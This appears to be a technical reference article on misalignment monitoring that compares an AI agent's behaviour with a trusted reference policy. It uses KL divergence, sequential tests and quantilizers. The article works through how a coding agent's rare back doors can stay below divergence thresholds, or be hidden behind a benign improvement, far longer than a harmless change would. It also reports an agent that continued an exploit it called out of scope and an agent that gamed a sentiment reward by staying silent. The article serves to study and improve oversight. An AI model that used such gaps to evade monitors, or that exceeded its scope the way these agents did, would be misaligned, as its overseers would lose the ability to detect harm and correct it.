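# Benign divergence from a reference policy and false alarms in misalignment monitoring

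## Reference policies, divergence and false alarms

One way to monitor an AI system for misalignment is to compare its behaviour with that of a system people already trust, often an older version of the same one. A monitor records what the system does, measures how far this departs from what the trusted system would have done, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. This method doesn't require working out the system's goals. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects it to change-point detection, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to detect shifts from a baseline while limiting false alarms.

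A company might use a coding agent, a language model that reads its code, edits files, runs tests and submits changes. Version 1 has worked there for six months, and the engineers who reviewed its work judged it safe. The supplier then releases version 2, which may have developed a habit of leaving itself a way back into the company's servers, or may just be better at programming. In both cases it will behave differently from version 1, and that difference is the monitor's only evidence.

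A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action or output in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to any prompt. Version 1 is the reference policy here, meaning the policy that the company takes to be acceptably safe. This trust can be limited to certain outcomes. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) require only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's messages and tool calls. A side objective is any result the agent's behaviour advances other than the task it was given, whether or not the agent intends it. Examples include a back door and a higher cloud bill that nobody wanted.

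Divergence is a number measuring how far two probability distributions differ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. With P for the monitored policy and Q for the reference, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over the monitored policy's own outputs, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose version 1 runs the full test suite before submitting in half of all cases and version 2 in nine cases out of ten. On that one choice the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when the monitored policy sometimes does a thing the reference never does. For agents, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) takes the comparison over the situations that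 the monitored policy itself reaches, which matters because a changed agent soon gets into situations its predecessor never saw.

### Why a gain on a side objective needs divergence

Each trajectory gets a payoff between 0 and 1 for the side objective. The simplest payoff is 1 if the run leaves a working back door and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected payoff the probability of a working back door. If version 2 gives every action the same probability as version 1 in every situation, and both work on the same tasks with the same tools, then each trajectory is equally likely under both versions. The two versions therefore have the same expected payoff, whatever the payoff measures.

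The argument has a quantitative form too. Write P(t) and Q(t) for the probabilities of a trajectory t and u(t) for its payoff. Version 2's gain over version 1 is the sum of [P(t) − Q(t)] · u(t) over all trajectories. Because u lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when u is 1 on exactly those trajectories that version 2 makes more likely and 0 on the rest. That largest value is the total variation distance, the widest gap between the probabilities the two policies give to any single event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, then limits total variation in terms of KL divergence:

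gain ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

Mroueh (2024) uses the same step in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* to explain why the reward gained in fine-tuning grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If the divergence over a whole run is 0.02 nats, version 2 can raise the probability of a back door, or of any other outcome, by at most ten percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 percentage points, so it no longer excludes any change. A long run can easily reach 2 nats because its divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps, so 200 actions at 0.01 nats each are enough.

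For outcomes that the reference almost never produces, KL divergence gives a tighter limit than the square-root bound. If version 1 leaves a back door in one run in a million, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows version 2 to do so in at most about 0.3% of runs. That is about three thousand times as often, but far below the 10% that the square-root bound allows. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to other distances as a safety measure because it ensures that a very bad outcome that is unlikely under the reference stays very unlikely.

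The simple square-root bound requires the payoff to have an upper limit. Mroueh points out that most reward models have none, and proves a similar bound for rewards whose extreme values are rare enough under the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty does not mitigate errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are less rare. The simple bound covers a back door, which is either present or absent. It fits money moved out of an account less well, because the amount may have no clear upper limit.

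The comparison must also use the trusted policy itself, not an imitation of it. Suppose the company has lost access to version 1 and trains a model to imitate its logs. Version 1 never deletes a backup, but the logs cannot rule out deletion, so the imitation gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. A version 2 that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from version 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that a small divergence from an imitation does not guarantee a small divergence from the policy it imitates. They also prove that in unfamiliar situations a capable agent can exploit the imitation's uncertainty to pursue its reward while diverging little from the imitation.

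The derivation holds whether or not u measures harm. If u is 1 when the run fixes the bug it was meant to fix, the same bound limits how much better version 2 can be at its job. Mroueh's reward is itself something desirable, a safety or alignment objective. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the upper limit with an exact value for the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty. That policy's gain in reward equals the penalty's weight times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This also holds for any reward. A version 2 with no divergence would bring no new back doors and no improvement. A large divergence could bring either, so divergence is necessary for new harm but not sufficient.

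### Where benign divergence comes from

Benign divergence is a real difference from the reference policy that does no harm or brings a benefit. Its most obvious source is greater capability. In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the company's model Claude had helped to find it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Earlier models had almost no chance of producing such an output. If that chance was one in a billion, which is a generous estimate, then a policy that produces the proof every time is at least ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, from the reference. That is ten times the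 divergence at which the bound above stops ruling anything out.

A check on the output settled the matter. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files. This precaution fits the distinction between task and side objective well. A correct proof completes the assigned task, but 17 million lines of unfamiliar code could in principle also do something else when run.

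A new version can also find a better solution to a task that the old one could already do. For example, version 1 might patch a login bug, while version 2 patches it and updates the security library that the login code depends on. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) discusses nearly this case and classes it as refinement of the task, whereas an agent that switches from the bug to optimising unrelated database queries has drifted. A divergence score can rise in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to work out the purpose of the task from the instructions.

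The agent may also be adapting to new instructions, tools or surroundings. If the company tells it to write in a different style or connects it to a new search index, its outputs change although the underlying model is the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists the retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal rules as places where drift can start. If version 1 never ran under the new conditions, its old logs are a stale baseline, and the company would have to rerun version 1 under those conditions to get a fair comparison.

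Ordinary model updates can bring both harmless changes and faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of successive Claude models on programming prompts. Database and authentication functions stayed stable, but tasks involving structured data varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra metadata. Such changes can break a downstream program, but none of them is a sign of a hidden aim. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a cruder measure for updates, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or authorising an action. They treat a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure, since an update may improve outcomes. The measure also misses changes in the content of an answer, such as a back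 door in an otherwise normal code submission.

### Two meanings of "false alarm"

A statistical false positive is an alarm raised when the monitored policy is the same as the reference. These alarms happen by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that even a single version contradicted its earlier answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when asked again. A monitor that treated every changed answer as a changed policy would therefore keep raising false alarms.

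Carefully run statistical tests control this error by design. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's replies one by one and tests whether the reference policy produced them. If it did, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm must stay below a chosen limit. A test that keeps such a limit even when it is checked after every observation is called a sequential test.

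Ignoring this requirement can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) ran an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after each observation, on streams of evaluation data in which nothing had changed. The test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while a sequential test raised one on about 3%. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) report a similar mistake in simulation. A threshold with a nominal error rate of 5% was calibrated on the wrong sample sizes and flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time.

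Better statistics fix mistakes of that sort, but they don't prevent practical false alarms, which are alarms raised on harmless behaviour, whether or not it has changed. Suppose the company runs a valid sequential test with a 1% limit on version 2, which is harmlessly better than version 1. The hypothesis that nothing has changed is false, so a sensitive test will correctly reject it given enough data. The 1% limit applies only when version 2 is identical to version 1, so every harmless upgrade could set off an alarm without violating the test's guarantee.

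Narayanan and Nagaraj, who write about AI agents in banks, call a drift score above the threshold "necessary but not sufficient" for action. They send moderate cases to a human reviewer so that a new but correct line of reasoning does not take an agent offline. When a supplier changes the underlying model, they suspend the agent and build a new baseline, because the old one would produce false alarms or false reassurance. In their simulation, which used synthetic data, all ten unchanged agents stayed within bounds and the monitor flagged all seven drifted ones. None of the seven had changed for the better, so the simulation provides evidence only about statistical false positives.

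A test can avoid some false alarms by using a tolerance, an amount of change that it ignores. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adds an adjustable tolerance to a sequential test that compares a model with a baseline. But a tolerance on overall divergence distinguishes changes only by size, so one wide enough to allow a large improvement would also allow a back door that causes only a small divergence.

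### The rates and the formula that links them

Four quantities describe how a monitor performs in use. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, and precision is the share of alarms that point to real harm. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate,

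precision = b(1 − m) / [ b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f ]

which is the formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events in general. The numerator is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged; the denominator adds the harmless ones that the monitor flags too.

A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate of failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs whose threshold flags 10% of trusted runs and which misses 36.8% of failures. On the test data, where 87% of runs were failures, its precision was about 0.97 or better. If only 1% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 runs would contain 100 failures, of which the detector would flag 63, and 9,900 sound runs, of which it would flag 990. Its precision would then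 be 0.06. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

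A false positive rate means little unless we know whether it is per action, per session or per model. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless actions will flag at least one action in about 63% of harmless 100-action sessions, if its errors are independent.

The choice of harmless cases matters just as much. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) held the attack rate at 2% and varied the harmless runs. One detector's precision was 0.117 against ordinary harmless runs and 0.039 against hard ones. A false positive rate that the company measures on version 1's own runs is therefore a poor guide to version 2, because those runs resemble the reference by construction, unlike the runs in which version 2 has found something better.

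## Formal results on what a divergence score can reveal

KL divergence is calculated only from probabilities. Suppose every run of the company's coding agent ends in one of three ways: an ordinary fix, an unusual fix that works better, or an unusual fix that leaves a back door. If we swap the probabilities of the two unusual outcomes in both version 1 and version 2, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so its value stays the same.

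If version 1 produces the two unusual outcomes equally often, the swap makes no difference to version 1 and changes only version 2. Let version 1 give the ordinary, better and harmful fixes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One candidate for version 2 moves to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so it finds the better fix four times as often. Another moves to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so it leaves a back door four times as often. The divergence of the useful candidate is

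0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ −0.235 + 0.555 + 0 = 0.32 nats

and the harmful candidate has the same divergence, with the last two terms exchanged. Their total variation distance from version 1 is also the same, at 0.3. So is any other score that depends only on the probabilities and ignores which outcome is which. More data won't help, because the tie is between the true distributions and has nothing to do with sampling noise. Even the time to an alarm is no guide, since the best achievable waiting time of a sequential test depends on the same KL divergence, as Harris and colleagues explain.

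Any threshold on the score therefore flags both candidates or neither. If harmful and harmless changes always came in mirrored pairs like this one, the monitor would flag the same share of each. Its precision would then equal the base rate, which the company could match by picking versions at random. If one version in a hundred were harmful, one alarm in a hundred would be for a harmful version.

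A cruder monitor drops the comparison and scores each output by its rarity under the reference. A further weakness of this method is that the scores depend on how the data is represented. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that re-expressing continuous data in new coordinates, with no loss of information, can give every point any chosen density. A ranking by rarity can therefore be reversed even if the model of the data is perfect. KL divergence does not have this problem, because new coordinates multiply both densities by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. Text has no coordinates to change, but a related problem arises because any particular 300-word commit message is extremely improbable under version 1, however routine it is. Someone has to decide which outputs count as the same outcome, and that decision reflects a view of which differences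 matter.

### When the reference makes harm rare

The tie depended on version 1 leaving back doors as often as it found better fixes, and nobody would trust such a version. A safe reference should produce harm much less often than useful novelty. The table gives the divergence for three references. In each row, version 2 produces one kind of fix more often and ordinary fixes less often by the same amount.

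| Version 1's probabilities (ordinary, better, harmful) | Change in version 2 | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | better fixes up by 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | harmful fixes up by 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.899, 0.1, 0.001 | better fixes up by 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.899, 0.1, 0.001 | harmful fixes up by 0.3 | 1.47 |
| 0.899, 0.1, 0.001 | harmful fixes up by 0.049 | 0.15 |
| 0.998999, 0.000001, 0.001 | better fixes up by 0.3 | 3.53 |
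| 0.998999, 0.000001, 0.001 | harmful fixes up by 0.3 | 1.47 |

The score is informative when version 1 leaves a back door in only one run in a thousand but finds the better fix in one run in ten. A limit of 1 nat would allow the improvement and block the version that leaves back doors in 30% of runs. But it would also allow a version that leaves them in 5% of runs. That version's divergence is about half that of the harmless improvement, so any limit low enough to block it would also block the improvement.

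In the last two rows, version 1 is too weak to find the better fix more than once in a million runs, and the improvement has more than twice the divergence of the back doors. A low probability under version 1 can mean that version 1 avoids an outcome or that it can't produce it, and the score is the same either way. The score therefore stops being informative when version 2 is much more capable than version 1, which is also when the company has the most to gain from the upgrade.

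A reference that merely imitates a trusted policy has a different fault. It assigns too much probability to some harms, and the previous section described Cohen and colleagues' result that a capable agent can exploit this. Their proof uses an idealised Bayesian imitator, which weighs every program that could have produced the trusted behaviour. For each such program, another acts identically until some unprecedented event and then searches for the highest reward. The second program is only slightly longer and fits all past data equally well, so the imitator must give it some probability. If the extra code takes 20 bits, that probability is at least 2⁻²⁰ times the first program's. An agent that switches after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, in total over the rest of its operation.

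More training data raises this limit only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. To look for the effect in a real model, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped its total KL divergence from the language model Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and receives half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence, and later ones added almost none. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

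The experiment doesn't fully confirm the theorem, since Cohen and colleagues consider both the model and the training too weak for that. But it does give a practical reason to add up divergence over a whole run, because the average per action would fall as the chat went on, even while the agent stayed silent.

### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

A divergence combines all outcomes into one number, so it doesn't show which outcomes gained or lost probability. The log-ratio ln(P/Q) of each outcome keeps that information. For the useful candidate in the worked example, the log-ratios of the ordinary, better and harmful fixes are −0.47, 1.39 and 0. For the harmful candidate, they are −0.47, 0 and 1.39.

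These numbers have an interpretation that comes from the way developers train language models. They often reward a model for good outputs and subtract a penalty, which is a weight β times the KL divergence from a reference. For a prompt x, an output y and a reward r, the policy that does best under this rule is

P(y|x) = Q(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy is the reference with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

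r(x,y) = β · ln( P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

The log-ratio equals the reward that the training maximised, apart from the scale β and a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call it the model's implicit reward. They prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same best policy, so behaviour cannot reveal that function. A company could use implicit rewards to rank two answers to the same bug report, but not to find out whether version 2 gains more from fixing bugs than from handling customer data, because those answers belong to different prompts.

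An implicit reward can be derived for almost any pair of policies, so it doesn't necessarily describe what the agent wants. If versions 1 and 2 give nonzero probability to the same actions, then version 2 is exactly the best policy for the reward β · ln(P/Q), however it came about. The harmful candidate's implicit reward for back doors is 1.39β whether its developer rewarded back doors, its developer rewarded short patches that happened to have holes in them, or a careless edit to the instructions caused the change. The log-ratio gives the direction in which the probabilities moved, but it can't be used to determine whether anybody intended the move or should welcome it.

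Harris and colleagues derive the same formula from a game in which an agent collects reward until a sequential test detects that it differs from the reference. The agent's best policy is again the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), where β is the most reward the agent can get per nat of divergence. The result requires the reference to lose reward on average and some other policy to gain it. The reward can be for anything, so the same formula applies to an agent rewarded for fixing a bug and one rewarded for inserting a back door.

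Inferring a goal from a direction of change requires an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity. They write about humans, but the proof uses only the policy. An agent that wants back doors and is good at making them would explain a record full of back doors. An agent that wants secure code and reliably does the opposite of what it wants would explain the record about as simply. We dismiss the second explanation because of what we already believe about agents, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that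 such beliefs cannot come from the observations alone.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) handles part of this problem by inferring a probability distribution over a language model's possible objectives instead of a single objective. The distribution narrows as evidence comes in, and the method flags unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred objective is unreliable. This helps when several rewards fit the same data, but it can't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because any such inference has to assume a planner.

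Log-ratios have had some success in identifying what changed, but the raw version can mislead. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested several variants on a model whose training had boosted ten known tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The plain log-ratio did not rank all ten at the top, but four variants did. One of these weighted each log-ratio by the new model's probability, and another treated all probabilities below about 1 in 22,000 as equal. Both reduce the influence of very rare tokens, for which a tiny absolute change in probability can produce an enormous ratio.

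Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model on ordinary web text. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities, and the difference between the two models' logits equals the log-ratio plus a constant for each context. The method counts which tokens most often appear among the largest increases. On a model whose training data included false facts about cake baking and Python comments, one variant grouped baking words separately from coding words. It also produced a group of fragments in capital letters, a trace of the headings in the training documents. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

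The tokens still need to be interpreted. Kocher and colleagues had a language model mark each one as relevant or not, and gave it a detailed description of what the training was about. An auditor of version 2 has no such description, and they note that an auditor may face both harmless stylistic traits and back doors in the same model. They cite an auditing exercise in which a team had to tell two deliberately underperforming models from three harmless decoys and classified only one of the five correctly.

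### A guarantee that needs no measure of harm

One formal result limits harm without requiring anyone to say what harm is. It replaces the average log-ratio with a cap on the largest ratio. Suppose version 2 makes no outcome more than k times as likely as version 1 does, so that P(y) ≤ k · Q(y) for every outcome y. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outcomes gives

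Σ P(y) · c(y) ≤ k · Σ Q(y) · c(y)

If version 2 makes no outcome more than k times as likely as version 1 does, the expected cost rises at most k-fold, whatever the cost is. The condition is also necessary, because if even one outcome became more than k times as likely, the expected value of a cost that falls only on that outcome would rise more than k-fold.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer around this condition. It ranks the available actions by how well they serve its stated goal, then picks at random from the best fraction of them, weighted by how often the reference would take each one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the reference, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. The post *when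 to use quantilization* explains that, for a given cap on the ratio, no other agent does better on the stated goal.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection when damage can be very large. Suppose the damage from a run of version 1 exceeds t dollars with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, which makes the average damage $2. Version 2 behaves the same way except that damage above a million dollars occurs once in 10,000 runs instead of once in a trillion. Its average damage is about $200, but its KL divergence from version 1 is only about 0.0017 nats. If version 2 instead differs only in that damage above a billion dollars occurs once in ten million runs, the average is still about $200 and the divergence falls to about 0.0000024 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that, for every heavy-tailed distribution, the average can rise by any amount while the divergence stays as small as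 one likes. A cap of k = 10 would rule out both cases, since it holds average damage to $20. Laidlaw and co-authors use an intermediate measure, the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio instead of the largest.

Total variation is a worse limit on an agent than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its reward within a total variation limit takes an action more often than the reference does only if that action maximises the reward. If the reward is faulty, those may be the actions to worry about, even when the reference is perfect.

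The cap on the ratio limits useful outcomes as well as harmful ones. If version 1 finds a valuable fix once in 1,000 tries, version 2 can find it at most k times in 1,000, or 1% of the time with k = 10. For version 2 to find it in 90% of tries, k must be at least 900, which would also allow a back door to go from one run in 10,000 to 9% of runs. If version 1 has a one-in-a-billion chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, the generous odds used earlier, k would have to be a billion for version 2 to prove it every time. The guarantee is useful only when version 1 makes harm much rarer than the useful result, which is also the condition under which the divergence score was informative. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own KL-based proposal, which they expect to allow performance somewhat above the human level but not the best possible.

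The cap must also cover the whole run. If each of 200 actions may be 1.05 times as likely as before, the ratio for the run can reach about 17,000. Actions that are unremarkable individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a back door consists of 20 small coding choices, each of which version 1 makes half the time. If version 2 doubles the probability of each choice, the one-in-a-million combination becomes certain. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they face a decision repeatedly.

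The guarantee also requires that costs are never negative, so it does not limit net harm when some effects are beneficial. Suppose version 1 accidentally adds a security hole in 10% of runs and closes one in another 10%, for a net effect of zero. With k = 2, version 2 may add holes in 20% of runs and close none. The guarantee holds for the added holes, whose number has only doubled, but the company's software now gets steadily less secure. *when to use quantilization* argues more generally that if hidden effects can be gains or losses of any size, only exact imitation of the reference limits the loss.

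The cap is also hard for a monitor to check. A company that can run both models can compute the ratio for each output that version 2 produces and raise an alarm when one exceeds k. But this check doesn't cover outputs that version 2 has yet to produce. If version 2 opens a back door once in 10,000 runs, the company could see a few hundred clean runs and still know little about the ratio for the back-door output.

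### Judgments that can be added to a divergence

To separate good changes from bad ones, a monitor needs information that the probabilities don't contain. The most direct addition is a measure of harmful outcomes, such as the number of known vulnerabilities in the submitted code. In the worked example, this measure distinguishes the two tied candidates, because the rate of back doors stays at 0.1 for the useful candidate and rises to 0.4 for the harmful one. But it covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure.

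People may also draw too broad a conclusion from an alarm of this kind. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Großmann wants the standard fixed in advance, because almost any bad result can be called unintended in hindsight. For a company, this means choosing the measure before looking at version 2's record.

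Checking actions against a permitted set tests whether the agent had the authority to act. The company might let the agent edit the repository and run tests, but forbid it to open network ports or create accounts. The check would then raise no alarm if the agent wrote a better algorithm in the repository, however improbable that algorithm was under version 1. It would raise an alarm if the agent created an account, even if the account did no damage. The check misses harm done with permitted actions, such as a bad edit to a file that the agent was free to change. Some definitions of authority cover more than a list of permitted actions. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) requires that an action serve the user's instruction, have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and plausibly contribute to the task, so applying it also means judging purpose and outcome. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition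 through a Holistic Framework* gives the most goal-based definition, describing drift as an unauthorised change in the agent's overall objective.

The task's own reward, such as the share of hidden tests that a patch passes, also measures outcomes, but only the ones the task is about. It can explain some of a divergence. If version 2 is far from version 1 and fixes many more bugs, some of the distance was needed to fix them. If it is just as far away and fixes no more bugs, the company has reason to look closer, though a harmless change of style would produce the same result. The reward cannot show that a version is harmless, because a patch that fixes the bug and leaves a back door passes every test for the bug.

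Depending on the question reviewers are asked, a human label records a judgment about an outcome (did the run do damage?), about authority (had anyone approved the step?) or about the agent's goals (was it deliberately working against the company?). Reviewers often can't judge goals from a transcript. Suppose an agent opens a debugging port to trace a fault and submits its work with the port still open. This is probably an oversight if the agent is weak, but it looks like sabotage if the agent is capable and leaves ports open only when no review is due. Because the transcript of this run could be identical in both cases, whether it shows intentional misalignment depends on the agent as well as the transcript.

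An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew it was exceeding its scope. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. One of the agents wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then argued for carrying on. Without that sentence, reviewers would have had to infer the agent's knowledge from its commands. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) finds a related limit: even when an agent is known to be misaligned, restricted observation may make it impossible to tell whether it is concealing its aims or its aims have drifted.

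The difficulty is worst in tests where people try to fool the monitor. They would begin by removing incriminating remarks from the agent's reasoning, and human reviewers wouldn't be able to label the transcripts that then got past the monitor with confidence either. A network scan can show whether the port was open, and an access log can show whether anyone had authorised it.

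## Sequential tests and how fast a harmless improvement is flagged

A company monitoring version 2 sees finished tasks one at a time and can't directly observe the model's divergence from version 1. After each task, it has to decide whether the evidence justifies an alarm. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard method for such decisions, the sequential probability ratio test.

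The test compares the reference with one specific alternative. Suppose version 1 completes 60% of its tasks, and the company wants to know whether version 2 completes 80%. The company starts with a score of 1 and, after each task, multiplies it by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the alternative divided by its probability under the reference. A success multiplies the score by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The company raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest probability of a statistical false positive that it will accept. With α = 0.001, the threshold is 1,000. Twenty-five straight successes would pass it, but 60 successes and 15 failures would bring the score only to about 957.

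If nothing has changed, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Under version 1 the average multiplier is 0.6 · (0.8/0.6) + 0.4 · (0.2/0.4) = 1, so the score neither grows nor shrinks on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. If the chance were higher, stopping at $1,000 would leave the gambler with more than a dollar on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the company checks the score. The score usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it, and *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes that the actual false positive rate is then below α.

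### The shortest possible wait

The logarithm of the score changes by the log-ratio of each result. If version 2 really is the alternative, the average change per task is the KL divergence. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to ln(1/α), which gives a lower bound on the wait:

expected number of tasks ≥ ln(1/α) / KL(P‖Q)

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this bound applies to every test that stays within its false positive limit and is certain to detect the change eventually. Wald's test comes proportionally closer to the bound as α shrinks. The proof assumes that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A coding agent's tasks meet that assumption only roughly, since one difficult bug can cause several failures in a row.

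### A better agent and a rare back door

The bound allows a direct comparison between a harmless change and a harmful one. The rise in task success from 60% to 80% has a divergence of

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915 nats per task

For the harmful change, suppose version 1 leaves a back door in one task in a million and version 2 in one task in 10,000. The divergence is

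0.0001 · ln(100) + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00046 − 0.00010 = 0.00036 nats per task

| Change in version 2 | KL divergence per task | Tasks to an alarm, α = 0.001 | Tasks to an alarm, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rises from 60% to 80% | 0.092 nats | 75 | 151 |
| Back doors rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 nats | 19,000 | 38,000 |

At 50 tasks a day, the company would get an alarm about the improvement on the second day and one about the back doors after more than a year. The harmless change's signal is about 250 times as strong. The two changes in the previous section's mirrored pair had equal divergence, but here the harmful change would pass a divergence threshold more easily than the harmless one.

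The back-door test is a little slower than the bound, with an average wait of about 23,500 tasks. Each clean task lowers the test's score slightly and each back door multiplies it by 100, so the test can raise an alarm only on a task with a back door, and never on the first one. An engineer who recognised the first back door would not wait for a second, but that requires judging the act itself, as the harm-based tests in the next section do.

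A single back door is much stronger evidence than a single success (4.6 nats against 0.29), but the improvement is flagged sooner because KL divergence weights each log-ratio by how often the outcome happens. The back-door rate would have to reach about 1.1% of tasks, 11,000 times the reference rate, to be as easy to detect as the improvement. Conversely, an improvement in the success rate from 60% to only 61.3% would be about as detectable as the hundredfold increase in back doors. The factor of 250 therefore depends on the chosen rates, but when harms are this rare, even a modest improvement is easier to detect than the harm.

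A lower α doesn't help, because the improvement is a real change. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles both waiting times and doesn't change their ratio. The company would need an α of about 10⁻⁷⁵⁹ to delay the alarm about the improvement to 19,000 tasks, and the alarm about the back doors would then take about 4.8 million.

Version 2 could also have both changes. The improvement would then set off an alarm after about 75 tasks, when the chance that even one back door had appeared was still below 1%. Engineers who investigated would probably find only better work. If they then accepted version 2 as the new reference, its rate of one back door in 10,000 tasks would become part of the baseline for later comparisons.

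### How sensitive change tests are in practice

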